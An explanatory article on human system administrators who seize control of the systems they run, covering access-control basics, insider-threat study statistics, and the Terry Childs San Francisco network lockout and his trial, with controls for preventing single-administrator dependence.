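# Cases of administrators seizing control of the systems they administered

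## What administrators control, and what it means to seize it

A system administrator is a person or program with the rights needed to configure a computer system and manage its users. Administrators create accounts, reset passwords, install software, keep backups and decide what each user may do. Every organisation that runs computers has to give this power to somebody, usually an employee or a contractor, and occasionally that person uses it against the organisation. The two best-known cases are Terry Childs, the engineer who in 2008 left San Francisco unable to administer its own network, and Edward Snowden, whose mass copying of files from the US National Security Agency (NSA) came to light in 2013. A few basic ideas from computer security help explain how different their actions were.

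### Proving who you are and being permitted to act

A computer system makes two separate checks on its users. Authentication establishes who a person is, by a password, a fingerprint or a code sent to a phone. Authorization determines whether that person may do what they have requested. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines authorization, in its core sense, as a right or permission to access a system resource. Access control applies these permissions. NIST's *Assessment of Access Control Systems* describes it as determining what legitimate users may do and checking every attempt they make. Administrators are legitimate users, so better authentication does little to stop them from misusing their access.

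An access rule specifies who may do what on a system, such as that Tom may read a file and Maria may change it. Portland State University's *Access Control and Authorization*, a course page, presents these rules as one table, an idea it credits to the computer scientist Butler Lampson in 1971. Each row is a user, each column is a file or other resource, and each cell lists what that user may do with that resource. Real systems don't store the whole table, which would be enormous and mostly empty, but it is the easiest way to see what an administrator controls.

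Suppose a small firm keeps everything on one server with three users. Maria owns the firm, Tom runs the website and Ruth administers the server. Maria has decided that Ruth should not know what other people are paid.

| | Payroll file | Website | Log of who did what | This table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | read, write | read, write | read | edit |
| Tom | none | read, write | none | none |
| Ruth | none | read | read | edit |

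Ruth opens the table, which is her job, and writes "read, write" into her own cell under the payroll file. The next time she asks for the file, the server checks her row, finds the permission and opens it. The server is working correctly, since it enforces the table as written. She can fill in the rest of her row the same way, including permission to write to the log. Then she deletes the word "edit" from Maria's row. The website stays up and Maria can still pay her staff, but she can no longer change any of the rules on her own server. This is a lockout, in which the owner of a system can no longer administer it, even if it keeps running.

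If a server enforces whatever the table contains, anyone who is allowed to edit the whole table has, in effect, every right the table can express. Ruth's row lists only the rights she has entered so far, and she can add any of the others.

A rule forbidding Ruth to read the payroll file is no help if it is stored in the same table, because she can edit it. If Maria installs a program that blocks Ruth from changing her own row, Ruth can still add a fourth user, give that user access to the payroll file and log in under the new name. She can also give Tom's account access and reset his password. The program therefore has to cover new accounts and password resets too, and it has to run somewhere Ruth can't reconfigure it. A limit on an administrator holds only if someone else controls the limit. Whoever runs the program then has a good deal of power, but the organisation can make sure that no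 one person has all of it.

### The standard tools

Most systems have a root account that can override the limits on all other accounts. In Portland State's sample table, root can read and write every file listed, including a system file that neither of the two ordinary users can open. A domain administrator on a company's Windows network has comparable power and can change rules and passwords across the organisation.

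Organisations need a recovery path, meaning any way for someone to get back into a system when its usual administrator is ill, gone or hostile. One such path is break-glass access, which the organisation keeps sealed for emergencies, recording and reviewing every use. It protects against a rogue administrator only if that administrator can't change the sealed password unnoticed.

The two-person rule requires a second person to approve an action or be present for it before it takes effect. Under this rule, Ruth's edit to the payroll column would wait until Maria confirmed it. Separation of duties is a wider idea, in which the organisation divides a task so that nobody can both carry it out and approve or check it. For instance, Ruth might run the server while an outside accountant reads the log.

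Revocation means removing a person's access, and disabling their named account is the easy part. The organization also has to end any sessions they still have open, invalidate any digital keys they may have on a laptop at home, and change any passwords they shared with colleagues.

An audit log records who did what on a system and when. It is of little use as evidence about an administrator who can write to it. The usual remedy is to copy events, as they happen, to a machine that someone else administers.

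### Four kinds of conduct

The permission table helps distinguish several things that administrators do with their rights and that people lump together. Administrators can shut others out by deleting their entries from the table, or by changing their passwords, which makes the entries useless. They can copy data they aren't allowed to take, which requires only a right to read. They can restore rights that the owner removed, perhaps through an old key or a hidden account. They can also alter records so that the log no longer shows what happened.

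Seizure in the strict sense means taking control of a system's access rules from the people entitled to set them. Shutting out the owner qualifies. Restoring one's own revoked rights qualifies if they include administration, because the administrator has reversed the owner's decision, but recovering a login that can only read a few files does not. Copying data does not qualify either, because the owner still has the system and can change every rule on it, though the loss of secrecy may be more serious than a loss of control. Snowden's case is mainly one of copying. Altering records is not seizure by itself, but it can hide one.

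Real incidents mix these. *Insider Threats Involving Supply Chain Risk* (2019), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, describes a subcontractor who administered systems for a US government agency. The contracting firm dismissed the subcontractor on a Friday after a failed drug test, but didn't tell the agency. Over the weekend the subcontractor dialled in through an unauthorised account set up earlier, changed passwords, disabled the server, deleted printers from the network and cleared the error logs. The agency's systems were down for twelve hours, at a cost of $60,000. Separate logs of dial-in connections still pointed to the subcontractor.

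### What collections of cases show

In *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005), the US Secret Service and CERT, Carnegie Mellon's computer-security programme, examined 49 incidents of sabotage by current or former employees and contractors in American critical infrastructure between 1996 and 2002. They used court records, investigators' reports and interviews to trace each incident from the harm back to the moment the insider first had the idea. They excluded cases in which the main aim was money or theft.

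Employers had given 57% of these insiders administrator access on hiring, and another 33% some other form of privileged access, meaning rights beyond those of an ordinary user. By the time of the attack, only 43% still had any authorised access, so the typical saboteur in this sample was someone returning after losing it rather than a serving administrator. In 31% of cases the employer had disabled the insider's access beforehand, and in 26% the insider had left and the employer had neglected to disable it.

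The insiders got back in much as Ruth did. A third used another person's username and password, and a fifth used an account they had created for themselves without permission. In 65% of the 26 cases with relevant information, the organisation hadn't changed shared passwords when the person left.

Keeney and colleagues found at least one triggering event in 92% of cases. The most common trigger was termination of employment (47%), followed by a dispute with a current or former employer (20%) and demotion or transfer (13%). Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of cases. Most of the insiders (62%) planned their attacks in advance, and in 31% of cases someone else, usually a coworker, knew something about it. The insiders attacked outside normal working hours in 58% of cases and entirely by remote access in 56%.

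In one case in the study, an administrator at a defence manufacturer removed the company's means of recovery before its software was destroyed. He had built the company's network alone and resented his shrinking role. He moved the software that ran the manufacturing onto a single server and intimidated a coworker into giving him the only backup tapes. After the company dismissed him for abusive behaviour, a logic bomb (hidden code set to go off later) deleted the last copy on the server. The company put the damage at more than $10 million and laid off some 80 people. The loss was far larger than was typical in the study, where 42% of the organisations lost $20,000 or less.

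Keeney and colleagues concluded from cases like these that organisations should use technical controls to enforce separation of duties and a two-person rule, so that planting destructive code would take more than one person. This is a sound inference from how the attacks worked, but the study included only attacks, so it can't compare organisations that had the rule with organisations that didn't.

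The Carnegie Mellon collection has grown a great deal since, and the seventh edition of the *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman et al., 2021) draws on more than 3,000 incidents, now including fraud and theft of intellectual property. Leaving the job was again the most common stress before an incident, with 375 terminations and 245 resignations, compared with 55 changes of position inside the organisation. The most common methods of sabotage were modifying critical data (135 incidents), deleting it (91) and denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable (79). Lockout is not among the top five categories, so these figures don't show how often administrators seize systems in the strict sense.

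Disgruntlement shows how much the findings depend on which cases are collected. In the 2005 sample, other people saw 57% of the insiders as disgruntled. The Software Engineering Institute's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2019) found signs of disgruntlement in 4.6%, or 51 people, of whom 34 had committed sabotage. The 2005 sample included only insiders who intended harm, while the 2019 figures also cover fraudsters and thieves, and the two studies may have coded disgruntlement differently. The security analyst Michael Robinson, working from legal cases, found that threats often came from high performers and executives rather than the stereotypical disgruntled employee, according to This Week Health's *Top Executives Exposed as Key Insider Threats in Cybersecurity Study*.

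In the same 2019 figures, only 11.5% of the insiders had colluded with another insider. This is weak evidence for controls that depend on a second person's honesty, such as the two-person rule, because most of the insiders presumably did not need an accomplice, and more might have found one if they had.

Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), an annual Data Breach Investigations Report that pools data from many organisations, covers 1,141 incidents of "privilege misuse", mostly insiders abusing access they properly had. Of these, 766 were breaches, meaning that data was confirmed to have been disclosed. They made up about 3% of all breaches, down from 7% a year earlier and 8% the year before that, according to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026). Verizon attributes part of the decline to changes in which organisations contribute data and how well they can detect malicious insiders. Convenience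 was a motive in 60% of the misuse breaches, as when an employee emails work files home, and a grudge in only 4%. Ordinary users were responsible for 54%, and developers and system administrators were also among those responsible. These figures are a poor guide to seizures of control, because the breakdowns by motive and culprit cover only breaches and so exclude lockouts that expose no data.

### Why the collections give no rate of abuse

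A case enters most of these collections only after someone notices the abuse, traces it to a person, decides to report it and, usually, gets it to court. Keeney and colleagues found that organisations may not report a case because the damage is too small to justify a prosecution, there is too little evidence, or they fear bad publicity. They drew their own cases from news databases, court databases and Secret Service files, and they warn that these may not represent the rest. In their sample, 90% of insiders faced criminal charges, but that figure reflects how the researchers found the cases and doesn't show how reliably prosecutors act. Gardner and colleagues' repository includes only people whom a court convicted or found liable. The Software Engineering Institute acknowledges that its figures leave out insiders who were never detected.

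The collections can't show how often administrators abuse their access, because they include neither the undetected abuses nor the total number of administrators. Forty-nine known cases in seven years are compatible with a true total of sixty or of six thousand. The figures on triggers likewise don't show how likely a dismissed administrator is to attack. Termination preceded nearly half of the attacks in the 2005 study, but nobody counted the administrators who lost their jobs in those years and did not attack.

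Selection probably distorts the mix of conduct in the known cases as well as their total number. In the 2005 sample, 63% of the incidents were detected because of an irregularity in the information or system and 42% because a system failed. People outside the security staff, including customers, detected 71%. Owners discover a lockout the next time they try to log in, but an administrator who copies files he is allowed to open may leave nothing unusual for a customer or colleague to notice. If he also controls the log, he can remove any traces.

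## Keeping one person from gaining sole control: San Francisco's network, 2005–2008

The conditions for a lockout can build up for years without interrupting anyone's work. In San Francisco they built up over about two years, and one manager knew of the most serious one fourteen months before the city lost control of its network.

Terry Childs worked for the city's Department of Telecommunications and Information Services (DTIS) from 2003 until the summer of 2008. The fullest account is the California Court of Appeal's *P. v. Childs* (2013), which upheld his conviction for denying computer services to an authorised user. It is a good guide to the technical facts, because Childs admitted most of them on the witness stand. It is less neutral about motives, because appeal judges read the evidence in the light most favourable to the jury's verdict.

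### Five core routers and two kinds of memory

In 2005 DTIS assigned Childs to configure and run FiberWAN, a new fibre-optic network that would give most city departments a shared connection to e-mail, databases and the internet. He had lobbied to set it up himself instead of leaving the job to Cisco, which made the equipment.

The network had five core routers, devices that choose the path data takes, at its centre. Two secondary sites had two each, and the main data centre had only one because that was all the budget covered there. If a core router failed, traffic moved to another, so engineers could repair part of the network while the rest kept running. Each department also had a smaller device that linked its offices to the core.

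A router follows a configuration, a file of instructions that sets the routes it uses, the connections it accepts and the passwords needed to log in. A running router works from a copy in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. Engineers normally save another copy in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power, and the router loads that copy when it restarts. If nobody has saved one, the router works normally until it loses power, then restarts without a configuration. Rebuilding a lost configuration can disrupt a network for days.

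The difference also matters when somebody loses a password. In *Loss of Network Control Incidents*, a talk to American university network managers, St Sauver (2008) explained the usual remedy. Someone with physical access to the router plugs a computer into its console port, restarts the router and sets a new password. The restart is safe only if the configuration survives it or somebody has a backup to reload. On some routers an administrator can also switch off the recovery feature. Anyone resetting the router can then only restore its factory settings, so a backup becomes essential.

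### How two administrators became one

At first every network engineer could read FiberWAN's configurations, and Childs and his assistant, Glacier Ybanez, both used the administrator password. The first department joined the network in 2006. By July of that year, Richard Robinson, the chief operating officer of DTIS, had received many complaints about outages, and he believed that undocumented changes to FiberWAN had caused some of the outages. A memo went out telling the engineers to track every change or face possible discipline. Childs apparently took it as an attack on his authority, and he threatened to go on stress leave if DTIS outsourced any FiberWAN installations.

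Ybanez then spent many months on another assignment, and Childs worked on FiberWAN alone. When Ybanez came back in March or April 2007, the password had changed and the backup configurations were no longer on a server that other engineers could open. Childs testified that his supervisor, Herbert Tong, had told him to remove them from the server so that unskilled people could not modify them. Childs refused to give Ybanez the new password because he feared that Ybanez would reveal it to management if pressed. Ybanez replied that he would, since the codes did not belong to him.

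Engineers often have good reasons to change a password when a colleague leaves a project, or to restrict who can open sensitive files. Childs's refusal to give Ybanez access was more serious because Ybanez was back on the project and needed it, and Childs was withholding it to keep the password from the people he worked for.

Tong learned by accident that only Childs could administer FiberWAN. In May 2007, a department had trouble reaching a state database while Childs was away without his phone or laptop. Tong told Ybanez to fix the problem, and Ybanez answered that he had no administrator access.

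The California Court of Appeal set out Tong's reasons for not acting. He thought Childs volatile but experienced and hard-working, and he was under pressure to finish the network, which he expected to take another six to nine months. He feared that Childs would work more slowly if confronted. He hoped that Childs would eventually share the password with Ybanez, or that DTIS could move him to another project before the matter became urgent. He also believed that Childs would not harm a network on which his own reputation depended, and that a new administrator could use the password recovery feature if all else failed.

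Tong was right about the harm, in that Childs never brought the network down. But Tong's most important assumption was that his fallback would work, and he didn't check it. That may well have been true in May 2007, but within a year Childs had made it false, partly with Tong's agreement. Waiting also increased the potential harm, because DTIS kept connecting departments to a network that only one person could run.

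Budget cuts had reduced the department's staff, and Childs was on call at all hours, according to Computerworld's *Sorting out the facts in the Terry Childs case*. But DTIS could still have had a second administrator without hiring anyone, because another of its engineers had already worked on the network and had once held its password.

Computerworld also reported that people throughout DTIS knew about the arrangement. Robinson, Tong's supervisor, learned of it only in June 2008. There was little oversight from outside the department either. The city's technology committee did not function effectively from 2003 through 2006, according to the San Francisco Budget Analyst's *Information Technology Resources*, part of an October 2007 audit.

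### The envelope nobody opened

When Childs took extended time off, he gave Tong a sealed envelope that he said contained the FiberWAN passwords. Tong never needed them. When Childs returned, Tong handed the envelope back unopened so that Childs would not suspect anyone of changing the configurations while he was away.

Nobody ever established that this arrangement, which looks like break-glass access, worked. The envelope may have held the right passwords, old ones or a blank sheet of paper. Even the right passwords might not have been enough. St Sauver pointed out that administrators often, and sensibly, limit the places from which anyone can log in to a router, but that a person who doesn't know the permitted places is as stuck as one who doesn't know the password. Childs later set such a limit. Because Tong gave the envelope back, the city held it only while Childs was on leave, and would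 not have had it if he had suddenly died or been incapacitated at another time.

Tong's worry was reasonable. If several people can use one password, the log doesn't show which of them made a change, and Childs could have blamed Tong for the next fault. The simplest solution was to give Ybanez an account in his own name, so that the log would distinguish his changes from Childs's. Failing that, Tong could have had the envelope tested in front of Childs. Ybanez would open it, log in from his own desk, and make and undo a harmless change. Childs would then set a new password and seal it in a new envelope, which somebody outside the team would keep permanently.

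### Closing the other ways in

In December 2007 the power failed at the city's Human Services Agency. When power returned, the agency could not connect to FiberWAN because its device stored its configuration only in volatile memory. Childs reloaded the configuration. The agency's information security officer told him that storing it this way was unacceptable.

Childs answered that he was protecting the device from anyone who might plug into it and use password recovery to obtain the configuration. He suggested switching off the recovery feature instead. The security officer agreed, and so did Tong, who saw it as a way to prevent hacking into the agency's device. Childs soon switched the feature off on department devices across the city, none of which held a backup configuration. He could not switch it off on the core routers, so he erased the configurations saved in their non-volatile memory.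 Recovering a core router's password required restarting it, which would now erase its configuration.

The security officer had found a real fault, a device that could not survive a power cut, but ended up approving a change that also removed a recovery path. Tong knew that Childs wanted to keep some configurations in volatile memory and told him not to, but was unaware that Childs had done it with all of them.

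There is a case for what Childs did. Loyola University Chicago's *Terry Childs*, a set of teaching notes sympathetic to him, describes blocking password recovery as standard practice when a device may not be physically secure. The notes also repeat reasons his lawyers gave in a bail motion: a colleague who kept computer viruses had passed one to Childs, perhaps by accident, and Tong had once made changes to FiberWAN that Childs thought technically wrong. St Sauver, however, thought disabling recovery was often a big mistake. Anyone who can touch a router can also cut its cables or steal its parts, so the owner has to secure the room anyway.

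St Sauver's argument is strongest for the main data centre, which was staffed around the clock behind several electronic locks, and weaker for a device in a department's office. But neither viruses nor meddling supervisors explain why Childs alone held the backups. He could have locked down every router and still left an encrypted copy of the configurations, and the means to decrypt it, in somebody else's safe.

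By February 2008 Tong had changed his mind about waiting. Ybanez needed administrator access for a police project, and Tong instructed Childs to provide it. Childs refused, and told Ybanez to call him if FiberWAN went down. He also told Ybanez that the configurations would vanish if Tong or other managers tried to reboot the system, which Ybanez thought was crazy. Tong then instructed Childs to give him the passwords. Childs refused again, saying that Tong might pass them to his own manager, that nobody else was capable of running the network, and that he had copyrighted the configurations. He had filed a copyright application in 2007, depositing a lightly edited version of the network's design where the public could inspect it.

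Tong had someone ask Cisco for technical help in regaining access, and told Robinson that they had to make a decision about Childs. Both steps were sensible, but they came nine months after the failure in May 2007, and Childs kept sole control for another five months after refusing. Meanwhile, Robinson looked into Childs's criminal record, which Childs had concealed when he applied for the job, and found grounds for dismissal. Robinson did not yet know that Childs was the only administrator, and if he had dismissed Childs that spring, the lockout would probably have begun then.

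The managers did require a second person to be present for one part of Childs's work. Staff needed a criminal background check to work on the law-enforcement systems, and Childs balked at taking one. From then until July 2008, Ybanez, who had passed the check, escorted him whenever he worked on that network. Ybanez could watch Childs, but he didn't have the FiberWAN password, so he couldn't have taken over from him.

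In March 2008 a fire cut the power at the secondary sites and took down two core routers. The others picked up the traffic, as designed. Childs appears to have gone to one of the sites and reloaded the configurations from a laptop. If the configurations had been saved on the routers, they would have recovered soon after the power returned, so the outage was another accidental test of whether the network could recover without him. The judges describe no attempt by managers to find out why Childs had to go there.

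After the fire he also installed terminal servers at both sites, which give remote access to a router's console port. DTIS had earlier refused to buy them, calling them unnecessary and insecure, so Childs supplied his own. He attached modems and telephone lines so that he could restore the routers from home. Engineers need a separate way into a failed network, because it can't carry the commands to repair itself, and St Sauver thought Childs might have intended nothing more. But only Childs knew the passwords, and he knew that the connections left no record of his use, so the city could neither use nor monitor them.

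### The last three weeks

By May 2008 DTIS had warned its staff of possible layoffs. Childs told a coworker that management couldn't touch him because he had "the keys to the kingdom". He later said this was a joke about his skill.

On Friday, June 20, the new security manager, Jeana Pieralde, came to the data centre to inventory FiberWAN's devices before a move to another building. Nobody had told Childs. The inventory required a scan that would list the devices and their configurations, which he had kept to himself. According to the judges, he ranted at her and photographed her with his phone until she locked herself in an office and called Robinson. CIO reported that in court filings Childs denied taking photographs and accused Pieralde of secretly searching staff workspaces and removing a hard drive.

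Robinson now learned that only Childs could administer the network. Over the next two weeks or so, he consulted Cisco, human resources, the city attorney's office and the police, and management decided to reassign Childs. Childs kept his full access throughout that time. The usual precaution would have been to revoke it before telling him anything, but no one else could do so.

Childs probably knew a change was coming. In IT World Canada's *Interview with Terry Childs juror*, Jason Chilton, a network engineer who served on the jury, said that Childs's manager had e-mailed Childs about organisational changes a week earlier. On July 8 Childs disabled the console port, which engineers call the port of last resort, on all five core routers. On the morning of July 9 he changed the password and set an access rule on the core routers that let administrators connect only from one particular computer.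 He testified that he set the rule because he would be working at the Hall of Justice that day and wanted access from there.

Robinson met Childs at the Hall of Justice later that day, told him of the reassignment and asked for the passwords. Childs first claimed he no longer had access, then gave passwords that did not work. Robinson put him on leave and took his identification, keys, pager and phone. Childs still had the city's laptop in his backpack, along with the access codes and an encrypted disc holding a backup of the configurations. DTIS staff searched his workspace and found no other copy.

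### Twelve days without an administrator

From July 9 to July 21, 2008, FiberWAN ran without interruption, but DTIS could not administer it. Staff and outside experts could not diagnose faults, do maintenance, review the configurations, or change them. They also could not remove Childs as administrator or replace him. More than 65 departments were on the network, and the city had to postpone connecting two more.

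The city also had to postpone a power shutdown at the data centre, planned for July 19 for maintenance on the building's main supply, because cutting the power could have erased the configuration of the core router there. An unplanned outage would have carried the same risk, and the city could not prevent one.

In Childs's locked laboratory, the searchers found two padlocked filing cabinets with holes cut in their sides. Cables ran through the holes to working devices that could have let someone enter the network from outside. Childs had told the police on July 10 that he would not try to get in, but the city could not safely rely on that. Staff disconnected the devices, and by July 11 they had installed equipment to watch for intruders. Their early attempts to regain access avoided anything that might interrupt service. These attempts had failed by July 17, and the technicians turned to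 riskier methods.

Police had arrested Childs on the night of July 12. On July 21 he gave the passwords and backup configurations to the mayor, Gavin Newsom, who visited him in jail. The first login attempt failed, but after Childs supplied more information, DTIS got in through one specific device. According to St Sauver, who relied on a prosecution filing, the connection was in a room at the Hall of Justice, and the police department's IT administrator had not known it was there.

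Two days later the city had regained the five core routers, but administrators were still locked out of the internet telephone system and of local networks at two departments, according to *Parts of San Francisco network still locked out* (2008). On August 28 staff found another terminal server, with a login screen that labelled it the personal property of Terry S. Childs. A city official told InternetNews.com, in an article that Datamation republished, that staff had probably removed it immediately, but St Sauver, citing press reports of court filings from September, said that the department was not sure where the server was.

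DTIS made the network a team project within days of July 21. By the time of the trial, several engineers had administrator access and could open a server that held a backup of the configurations, much as in 2005.

### What it cost

The city paid outside consultants $646,000 to evaluate FiberWAN and spent $220,000 worth of staff time regaining access. An expert testified that if the city had never recovered access, rebuilding the configurations would have cost $300,000.

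A judge ordered Childs to repay the city about $1.49 million. According to the full opinion in *People v. Childs*, available on FindLaw, $379,861 of this was for regaining control of the network between July 9 and July 21, the day he gave up the passwords. The remaining $1,105,929, nearly three-quarters, was for work done after the city regained access. These totals overlap with the figures for consultants and staff time, so they can't be added to them.

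The first amount is more than the $300,000 estimated for rebuilding the network's configurations from scratch. But that estimate doesn't appear to include the cost of the serious interruption that rebuilding would have caused for dozens of departments.

Most of the later money went to finding out what Childs had done and making sure he couldn't return. Consultants and staff reviewed firewalls and other security devices he had been able to reach, checked whether he still had access to city data, and installed a new security system. Childs objected that some of this was an upgrade, and that the city would have had the same costs if he had handed over the passwords and resigned. The judges disagreed, but his second point has some force as an explanation of the cost. Nobody else had been able to inspect the core of the network for more than a year. The city would therefore have had good reason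 to pay for a thorough review however he left, though having a second administrator would have made that review much cheaper.

### Errors in other accounts

Many descriptions of the case were written in its first days, and the opinion contradicts several of them. The arrest took place on the night of Saturday, July 12, 2008, but Miller (2008), in *SysAdmin Controls SanFran Computer Network*, wrote that it was on Sunday, and other accounts dated it to June.

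Early reports also made the lockout sound much broader than it was. 6abc's *Man accused of hijacking San Fran network* (2008) said Childs had locked officials out of confidential files, and Miller described the network as storing e-mails and payroll records, although FiberWAN carried this data between offices rather than storing it. Departments could still use their files, and residents could pay taxes and parking tickets online, as The Christian Science Monitor's *A city locked out of its own data network* reported. The security writer Bruce Schneier later added a correction to his post, *Disgruntled Employee Holds San Francisco Computer Network Hostage* (2008), describing the event as an administrator lockout and not a complete shutdown. The city had some reason to worry about its data, because network engineers can usually read unencrypted traffic as it passes, and officials could not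 at first tell whether Childs had done so.

Some accounts also misdate the start of the trouble. Schneier quoted a report that the tampering started on June 20, 2008, the day of the confrontation with Pieralde. Ron Vinson, the department's chief administrative officer, told The Christian Science Monitor that the city discovered Childs's exclusive access after hiring a security chief, but Tong had known about it for about a year by then. Loyola University Chicago says nobody asked Childs to share the passwords with his supervisors until the final dispute, which overlooks Tong's instructions in February.

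### Testing for a second administrator

Vinson told The Christian Science Monitor that the department had disaster plans and backups, but that it had designed them for events such as earthquakes and had no instructions for a disaster caused by an employee. A plan for the sudden loss of an administrator would have dealt with much of the same problem. An administrator can die, fall ill or resign, and in each case the organisation needs somebody else who can run the system. It can check that it has such a person without suspecting the administrator of anything. If DTIS had routinely checked this for every system, Childs would have had less reason to take the check as an insult.

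The warning signs came in this order:

| Date | What happened | What managers could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| July 2006 | Robinson linked outages to undocumented changes | Whether the configurations matched the records of changes |
| Spring 2007 | Childs refused a returning colleague the new password | Who could still log in, and who held a backup |
| May 2007 | Nobody could fix a fault while Childs was away | Why Ybanez had lost access |
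| December 2007 | A device lost its configuration in a power cut | Whether any other device would do the same |
| February 2008 | Childs refused direct instructions to share access | Whether Cisco could get in without him |
| March 2008 | Two core routers went down, and Childs apparently had to reload configurations by hand | Whether the core routers had saved configurations |
| May 2008 | Childs boasted of holding the keys | Whether the boast was true |
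| June 2008 | Childs confronted the person making an inventory | What the inventory would have shown |

These signs are much clearer in hindsight. Many engineers are possessive about their work and never lock anyone out. According to evidence at the trial, fewer than one in a thousand Cisco networks ever needed an intervention like San Francisco's. A manager who tried to predict lockouts from such behaviour would mostly accuse innocent people. The checks in the last column are more useful because they don't depend on judging anyone's character.

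The first task is to count the people who can administer each system without help. This requires checking the system's accounts and asking who knows any shared passwords, because a staff list doesn't show who has access. In May 2007, a staff list would have shown two engineers on FiberWAN, but only one could log in.

The second person then has to prove this by logging in from a normal place of work, without help from the first, and making, saving and reversing a harmless change. Next they load a backup held by somebody outside the team onto a spare device. St Sauver suggested that the chief information security officer keep the backups, calling this a basic matter of separation of duties. Only after loading the backup should they restart a real device to see whether it comes back on its own. The order matters because restarting one of FiberWAN's core routers in early 2008 without a usable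 backup would have destroyed the configuration the restart was meant to test. With a backup, the engineers could have restarted the core routers at the secondary sites one at a time while the others carried the traffic.

If any part of this fails, the organisation should treat the failure as an incident. Somebody above the immediate supervisor should hear of it the same day, one named person should have a deadline for fixing it, and nobody should connect anything new to the system until the second person passes. The supervisor shouldn't handle it alone because he may have a reason to delay. Tong, for example, needed Childs's goodwill to finish the project on time, so he had a strong reason to put off the confrontation. DTIS waited nine months before ordering anyone to fix the problem, though it would probably have ordered repairs to a dead core router much sooner.

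A successful test shows only that a second person could administer the system that day. An administrator with full rights can delete a colleague's account in a moment, and Childs made some of his most damaging changes on July 8 and 9. St Sauver recommended a free program called RANCID, which logs in to each router, compares its configuration with the previous copy and e-mails any differences to a list of people. If other staff had been on that list, they could have learned of the disabled console ports before the meeting with Childs. Childs could have blocked the program by changing the password it used, but somebody else could have noticed that the reports had stopped.

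Adding a second administrator also adds a person who could misuse the access. With full rights, Ybanez could have locked out Childs, or either of them could have copied the data passing through the routers. The test ensures that the city doesn't depend on one person, but the city also needs other controls to limit what each administrator can do.

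## Settling who may demand or refuse the passwords: the Childs trial and the RubyGems dispute

Administrators are supposed to refuse some requests for passwords, because attackers pose as managers and real managers sometimes ask for access they don't need. Terry Childs said he refused for reasons like these, and a jury had to decide whether he was entitled to. In 2025 the people who ran a shared software library for the Ruby programming language began a similar dispute, and part of it was still unsettled by the summer of 2026.

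### The charge against Childs

Prosecutors charged Childs under section 502(c)(5) of the California Penal Code, which applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission disrupts computer services or denies them to an authorised user. They also brought three counts alleging that modems he had attached to the network illegally provided access to it. The trial judge dismissed the modem counts in August 2009, according to the opinion on FindLaw, so the jury never ruled on whether his dial-in connections were a crime.

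To convict Childs on the remaining count, the jury had to find that he knew he had denied computer services, knew he was denying them to an authorised user, and had no permission to do so. The prosecution also had to prove that he was acting outside the scope of his employment, which covers acts "reasonably necessary" to an employee's assigned work. The judge's instructions defined computer services broadly enough to include almost any use of a computer system, but did not define an authorised user.

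### The case for refusing

On July 9, 2008, Childs walked into a meeting he later described as an ambush. Richard Robinson, the department's chief operating officer, was waiting with someone from human resources. A speakerphone connected the room to the data centre, where Childs's supervisor, other staff and Cisco employees were listening so they could try any passwords he gave. A police inspector joined later and warned him that refusing could be a crime.

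Three experts testified that it was unwise to give out an administrator's password over a speakerphone. A defence expert added that managers generally don't need administrative access to their own networks and that giving it to them is not good practice. Childs could therefore argue that the city had asked him to break a basic rule of his profession by revealing the password, with other people listening, to a manager who couldn't have used it safely.

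He also said the department's managers were too lax about security. He argued that once they had reassigned him, nobody left in the department was qualified to run FiberWAN, so there was no authorised user he could have denied service. The network kept running throughout the lockout. He said that if the law still counted the lockout as a denial of service, he had made a reasonable mistake.

Finally, Childs argued that this was an employment dispute. The city had suspended him, not dismissed him, and his hearing was set for July 18. Section 502 lets the victim of a computer crime ask a civil court for an order, and Childs wanted an expert to tell the jury that the city should have tried this before spending so much on consultants. The judge excluded the testimony, and the appeal judges agreed that the city had no duty to sue first. Still, his suggestion had practical merit, because a court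 could hardly be called unqualified and its order would have specified exactly who was entitled to the passwords.

### The prosecution's answers

Childs's conduct at the meeting undercut his explanation of it. If the speakerphone worried him, he could have asked Robinson to switch it off or offered to log in another engineer privately. Instead he said he no longer had access, gave false passwords and denied having any backups. The prosecution pointed out that he did not mention security that day. His stated objection was that Robinson was not authorised. He then withheld the passwords for twelve days, and for most of that time nobody was asking for them over a speakerphone.

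The prosecution also used Childs's copyright application against him. In July 2007 he had applied to register FiberWAN's design and configurations as his own work, although he had previously acknowledged that they belonged to the city and that federal security rules protected them from disclosure. He filed an update in January 2008. The papers revealed the non-public locations of some network devices and went to the Library of Congress, where anyone could inspect them. Childs testified that he hadn't known the papers would be open to the public. Even so, he had sent confidential details to outsiders but withheld the passwords from his supervisor, which is hard to reconcile with a concern for secrecy.

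Although there was no outage, the prosecution argued that the city had lost the ability to maintain the network or add departments to it. Jason Chilton, a juror and network engineer, told IT World Canada that the jury found this point easy. The service Childs had denied was the ability to administer the routers and switches.

Childs's argument that his managers were unqualified was better, but he confused the right to order a handover with the skill to receive one. Robinson didn't need to know how to configure a router to decide who should. The city could have named Glacier Ybanez, the engineer who had once held the password, to receive it, and Childs could have insisted on someone like him. Even Childs's union representative, who was told about the meeting in advance, declined to attend after concluding that the department had a right to the information.

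### An authorised user, inferred from an e-mail

The jury spent most of its time on who counted as an authorised user, a term the instructions left undefined. Chilton and the other jurors looked for a city policy on this and found that the city had never formally adopted one.

The jurors settled the matter with an e-mail from late June 2008. Childs's manager had asked him to create accounts with access to certain routers and switches. Childs did so and sent back the user names and passwords, copying Robinson. The jurors asked why, if he thought Robinson was not authorised, he had sent him working credentials shortly before the meeting.

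This is decent evidence of what Childs believed, which mattered because the charge required knowledge. It is weaker evidence of the city's rules, since people copy their bosses on e-mails out of habit, and a login for some devices does not give control of the whole network. If the city had had a one-page policy, the jurors would not have had to infer the rules from such evidence.

During deliberations, the only juror in favour of acquittal told the judge in a letter how the others had voted and warned that he might not be impartial if he lost his lunch break. The others complained that he was using his own definitions instead of the court's. The judge replaced him with an alternate, and the new jury convicted Childs that afternoon. The appeal judges upheld the removal because the juror had broken the rules on secrecy and threatened to be biased.

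Childs received four years in prison in August 2010, two for the offence and two because the damage exceeded $200,000. In May 2011 the court ordered him to pay $1,485,791 in restitution. He left prison that year, having served much of the sentence before the verdict, according to Courthouse News' *Man Behind S.F. System Lockout Deemed Guilty*.

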